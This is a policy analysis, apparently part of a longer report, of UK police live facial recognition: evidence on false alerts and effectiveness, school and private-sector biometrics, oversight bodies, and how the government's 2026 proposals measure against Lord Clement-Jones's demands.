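Watchlist size also matters to passers-by, because in the laboratory's tests a list ten times as long produced ten times as many false alerts. This counts against Holgate and Farbey's argument that if a watchlist can already locate some people, adding more names does not intrude any further on innocent passers-by. London's lists are now about 17 times as long as the ones South Wales Police used on Queen Street in 2017, so limits on who can go on a watchlist would protect passers-by as well as the people named on it.

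Accurate software can still have unequal effects if police use it mainly in certain neighbourhoods. Clement-Jones made this point in 2022, citing early trials at the Notting Hill Carnival and in Newham, in east London. It is probably his best argument on bias, and the laboratory's tests cannot refute it. In Thompson's case, the judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could be unlawful, but said the claimants had barely argued the point.

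Some of the worst examples in these debates are not about LFR. In March, Baroness Doocey described how police held an innocent man in Southampton for nearly ten hours over a burglary 100 miles away, because an algorithm had wrongly matched him to CCTV footage. She said Home Office research had found that the algorithm produced more false matches for black and Asian faces. The case is a good reason to regulate retrospective searches, but it involved a different system and so is not evidence about the live cameras on London's streets.

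### The case for using it

Police argue that LFR finds people they would otherwise miss. SC Media reported that the Croydon pilot led to 173 arrests from more than 470,000 passers-by, about one for every 2,700. One arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. The Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, says in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing "will fail" if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals.

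The arrests are a benefit, but the total does not show how many of these people police would have caught anyway. Lord Strasburger, who had watched some deployments, suggested that the 20 or so officers standing around would find more wanted people by knocking on their doors. He offered no figures, and some wanted people have presumably left their last known address. A proper comparison would need the cost of each method, but Garbett (2026) complains in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that the force has not been open about the true cost of its deployments.

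Falls in crime are even harder to interpret. Croydon's pilot ran from October to March, so comparing it with the months before would mix the effect of the cameras with the change of season. The officers waiting nearby might deter thieves even without the software. Police also tend to use LFR where crime is unusually high or rising, and unusually high figures often fall by themselves. A better test would compare Croydon with similar town centres that had the same number of extra officers over the same months but no cameras, and would check whether crime had moved to neighbouring streets.

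Baroness Williams's example from 2022 has similar problems. She said that nobody reported a stolen phone at a Cardiff concert where police used LFR, while similar concerts elsewhere had seen more than 220 thefts. The difference is large, but it comes from one concert, and the others may have had different crowds, venues and policing.

Lord Hogan-Howe defended LFR by pointing out that private businesses had used facial recognition for more than a decade, beginning with a London wine bar that wanted to keep out violent customers and thieves. He argued that if Parliament restricted only the police, they would have less access to a useful technology than shops do. Clement-Jones said this was not a bad case at all, and that both sectors needed a legal framework. Clement-Jones's amendment already covered private users, so the objection did not really apply to it.

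Gikay argues more directly against Clement-Jones's original demand. He thinks moratoria prevent lawmakers from learning how to regulate well, because they cannot know which rules work until police have used the technology under some rules. London's experience partly supports this view. The Metropolitan Police rewrote its policy after a review of its operations, and false alerts became much rarer once it raised the threshold.

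But police could have learned some of this without stopping anyone, since the National Physical Laboratory tested the software on recorded footage. The force also rewrote its policy while Thompson was suing it, although it had decided on a review before he sued. In 2019 the London Policing Ethics Panel recommended holding no more trials until police had studied the results of two independent evaluations. The panel did not think its ethical concerns were reasons to reject LFR altogether. Police would have missed little learning during a short pause like that, whereas the 2020 bill set no end date in its title and could have stopped live use for years. Gikay's argument is much weaker against the 2026 amendments, which would have let police keep using LFR for serious crime and learn from it.

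## Who should oversee biometric surveillance, and do the 2026 proposals meet his demands?

Clement-Jones's objections extend to schools, shopping centres and other places where the police do not run the cameras. In all of these places, he wants Parliament to set the rules and someone other than the organisation using the technology to enforce them. The government's November 2026 proposals would give him an Act and a new watchdog, but apparently leave the decision to deploy live facial recognition with the police.

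### Schools

On 4 November 2021 he opened a short Lords debate about schools that scan pupils' faces to take payment for lunch. Nine schools in Ayrshire, Scotland, had just adopted the software. According to Parallel Parliament's *Biometric Recognition Technologies in Schools* (2021), he told peers that 27 schools in England already used it and about 35 more were due to start.

He mistakenly called this "live facial recognition in schools". The supplier explained that the system does not record continuously and that someone at the till has to touch a screen to start it. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, for Labour, correctly said that the pupil knows about the scan and somebody has consented to it, whereas live facial recognition picks people out of a crowd.

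Clement-Jones's better argument was that schools did not need the software because they had plenty of other ways to take cashless payments. He also doubted that a child's consent means much when a school is asking for it, and wanted data protection law to protect under-18s far more fully. Baroness Chisholm of Owlpen, replying for the government, more or less conceded the first point. Schools must offer an alternative to any pupil who refuses, so they have to run two systems, and she repeated other peers' question about why they did not keep the old one.

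The law on biometrics in schools is stricter than the law on police LFR. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, a school normally needs parental consent before it processes a pupil's biometric data, and the pupil can refuse even if the parents agree. But nobody was checking whether schools complied. Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat, said the Department for Education held no information about which kinds of biometrics schools used or who supplied them. The department's guidance dated from March 2018, still cited a superseded data protection Act and did not mention facial recognition.

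Baroness Chisholm said the decision rested "entirely with individual schools", so the department had no reason to collect such data. She promised to update the guidance "imminently". Seven months later, Clement-Jones complained in a debate that no new guidance had appeared (Parallel Parliament, *Schools*, 2022).

She also relied on the Information Commissioner, who can ban a school from processing biometric data in serious cases. Her point had some support, since North Ayrshire Council had paused its system after the Commissioner's office intervened, but by then the schools had already adopted the software. The episode suggests that an Act would not satisfy Clement-Jones unless someone was responsible for checking whether people obeyed it.

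### Private sites and police images

In the regret debate of February 2022, recorded in Hansard, he gave two examples of private sites that had used images from the police. The Trafford Centre, a shopping centre in Manchester, scanned every visitor against watchlists from Greater Manchester Police for six months in 2018. He put the total at about 15 million people, but this is probably the number of visits, since 15 million is more than a fifth of the UK population. The Metropolitan Police and British Transport Police had also provided images for use on the privately owned land around King's Cross station in London, though both forces initially denied this.

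The Surveillance Camera Code does not bind private operators, so a police force could in principle avoid the Code's limits on where it uses LFR by giving its watchlist to a shopping centre and letting the centre do the scanning. Data protection law would still apply to both.

No minister seemed keen to take responsibility for the problem. Baroness Williams, for the Home Office, told Clement-Jones that private use was a matter for the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Three months earlier, Baroness Chisholm had said that the department "really needs to get involved" in the schools question.

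Police put up signs for passers-by, but they do not normally tell people that they are on a watchlist, and there is no dedicated appeal process for those who are. In late 2021 a Lords committee examining the revised Code urged authorities always to make clear who objectors could complain to. Lord Rosser raised the point again in the regret debate, and the minister did not really answer it.

### The existing commissioner

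England and Wales already have a Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who promotes the Code, but the post is weak. Lord Anderson told peers that Tony Porter, a former Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had done the job part-time and without powers of inspection, audit or sanction. Porter's successor, Fraser Sampson, tried to get a single sentence about ethics added to the revised Code, but reported that the government found even this too "burdensome".

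The last government then tried to abolish the post. Biometric Update's *UK data protection bill advances despite warnings on AI alignment with EU* reported that a data protection bill would move some of the commissioner's work to the Information Commissioner's Office. It also reported that two academics feared this would leave some areas without government oversight. Lord Strasburger, who then chaired Big Brother Watch, had attacked the idea in the schools debate. The bill lapsed at the 2024 general election and the post survived.

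In the schools debate, Clement-Jones pointed to Scotland, where a new commissioner was to oversee a biometrics code. According to the commissioner's own account, *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics*, the Scottish Parliament nominates and funds the commissioner, who reports only to it. The commissioner maintains a statutory code, has legal powers to ensure compliance with it, and takes complaints from people whose data is involved. That is close to what Clement-Jones wants from a regulator, although he noted that the Scottish code does not apply in schools either.

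### What the government proposes

The government opened its consultation on 4 December 2025. In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2025), said the new framework should enable police to use facial recognition "at significantly greater scale". She and Clement-Jones both want legislation, but he mainly wants it to restrict the police, while she also wants it to give them the confidence to use the technology more.

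The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. The Home Office had promised to respond within 12 weeks, by early May, but did not publish its response until 4 November. It received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails but did not treat them as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

In its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office promises a statute with "specific powers and obligations" for police and other public bodies. If Parliament passes it, it will meet Clement-Jones's most basic demand, an Act that deals with facial recognition. Ministers now call the existing law a "patchwork", as he did in February 2022.

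Extending the statute to other public bodies risks giving them new powers, so Lord Blencathra's worry that facial recognition would spread to hundreds of authorities applies better here than it did to Clement-Jones's amendment. But JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, had a good reason for wanting the framework to include councils, the tax authority and the benefits department: they enforce the law too. Parliament could regulate these bodies without allowing them all to use LFR.

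A new independent body would take over the work of the existing regulators, with more powers than they have. It would advise on standards, scrutinise police use and make recommendations to ministers about new technologies. It could also take enforcement action against forces that broke the rules. The Home Office says that in extreme cases this could end in an injunction, a court order stopping the force from using the technology.

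Clement-Jones also wanted to involve a judge, but to approve a deployment before police scanned anybody. Under the government's proposals, police approve and carry out the deployment, and a judge hears about it only if the watchdog discovers a breach and goes to court. South Wales Police finished its 2017 deployment on Queen Street in eight hours, so an injunction would almost certainly have come too late for the shoppers there.

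An injunction has an advantage over prior approval because it could stop all of a force's deployments at once. If a judge refused one application for approval, the force could make another. The judge would also probably hear only the police's side, whereas a watchdog could collect its own evidence. Parliament could still add prior approval to the government's scheme without changing much else in it.

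**The test for using LFR.** The new law would require use to be "intelligence led and proportionate". The Home Office says police would use the technology only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". Taken literally, this test is easy to meet, because a wanted person could be present in almost any busy town centre. The existing Code is stricter. According to the Lords committee that examined it, the Code restricts LFR to places where police have "reasonable grounds to expect" someone on a watchlist. The Home Office wording comes from a press notice, and the bill's final wording may well be tighter. A statutory test would also bind police more firmly than the Code does.

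The word "wanted" is also a problem. In the same announcement, ministers praise police for using facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival. Police arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification rules. They had a reason to check on the other 79, but nothing in the announcement suggests that those 79 were wanted. Either the law will allow watchlists to include people who are not wanted, or police will have to stop using the technology in this way.

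Jones did suggest that some matters are too minor. TechRadar's *Civil liberty groups say the UK police's live facial recognition tech is 'intrusive' and 'indiscriminate'* reports that she would not expect police to use the technology to find her over an unpaid parking fine. Clement-Jones's amendment drew the line at serious crime, and many offences fall between that and an unpaid parking fine.

Any technology that law enforcement uses would need rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. This would help with the problem South Wales Police had in *Bridges*, when the manufacturer would not disclose its training data, because a tester can measure errors without it. Testing would not address Clement-Jones's complaint that police may use accurate software mainly in certain neighbourhoods.

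The government would write a statutory code for police in consultation with the watchdog, and all forces would have to "abide by" it. At present, forces need only have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code. But if the watchdog can't start work until Parliament has passed the bill, the new code will come even later, and police will keep using LFR under the old rules until then.

A separate code would cover businesses, including shops, that use facial recognition against crime. This goes further than the consultation, which Page criticised in *Two cameras, two rules* as framed too narrowly around law enforcement. He argued for consistent standards for police and private users. The code would presumably apply to any future case like the Trafford Centre's. The government also wants businesses to complement police work, which could mean more sharing of images, so the code will need to specify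 when police may hand over a watchlist.

Biometric payment systems for school lunches would probably fall outside both codes. According to EconoTimes, the framework for public bodies covers law enforcement and certain safeguarding work.

### How the proposals compare with his demands

Clement-Jones does not seem to have commented publicly on the November proposals, so his verdict on them is unknown. Judged by what he has asked for since 2020, they do best on enforcement and private users:

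| His demand | What the government has announced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | No pause, and more vans for police | Not met |
| Serious cases only | Use must be proportionate, with no announced threshold of seriousness | Not yet known |
| Prior judicial authorisation | A court may become involved after a breach | Not met |
| Protest limits | No specific rule announced | Not yet known |
| Parliamentary approval of the code | A statutory code, with no announced procedure for approving it | Not yet known |
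| Watchlist criteria | A reference to "wanted people", but no list of categories | Not yet known |
| Independent enforcement | A watchdog that can seek an injunction, with its other powers unclear | Partly met |
| Private users | A separate code for businesses that use the technology against crime | Partly met |

Of Clement-Jones's two unmet demands, prior approval by a judge matters more than a moratorium, because he had stopped asking for a general pause by 2026. Judicial approval was central to his speeches that year, although his amendment did not strictly require it.

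The Police Reform Bill should clarify most of the unknowns, but the government had not yet published it on 17 November, when the current commissioner, William Webster, responded to the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). Webster said he was "very supportive" of their general direction. He liked the compliance powers, the extension beyond the police and the proposed single oversight body, which should make a "cluttered" system easier to understand. He had also seen forces do things differently at recent LFR deployments, which is some evidence that national guidance has not produced consistent practice.

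His support matters because he agrees with Clement-Jones about the risks. He calls LFR intrusive and thinks it conflicts directly with rights to privacy, expression and peaceful assembly. But he is not a neutral judge of the new watchdog, which would presumably absorb his office.

Webster listed seven questions that the response leaves open. He asked what meaningful oversight would involve in practice and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. He also asked who would decide whether a particular use of the technology is effective and acceptable, how national standards would emerge, and how anyone would enforce the rules against businesses. Because the question about enforcement is unanswered, Clement-Jones's demand on private users counts as only partly met. A shop could ignore an unenforced code, much as schools could ignore the 2018 guidance.

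The remaining two questions are the most relevant to Clement-Jones's case. Webster asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and which safeguards ministers would put in the Act and which in the code. Peers can amend a bill clause by clause, but they can usually only accept or reject a code as a whole. Ministers laid the revised Surveillance Camera Code before both Houses in November 2021, and it took effect on 12 January 2022, three weeks before the Lords debated it. Clement-Jones complained that there had been "no proper democratic scrutiny". If the new Act requires only that use be proportionate and leaves watchlists, protests and the seriousness of offences to the code, he could make the same complaint.
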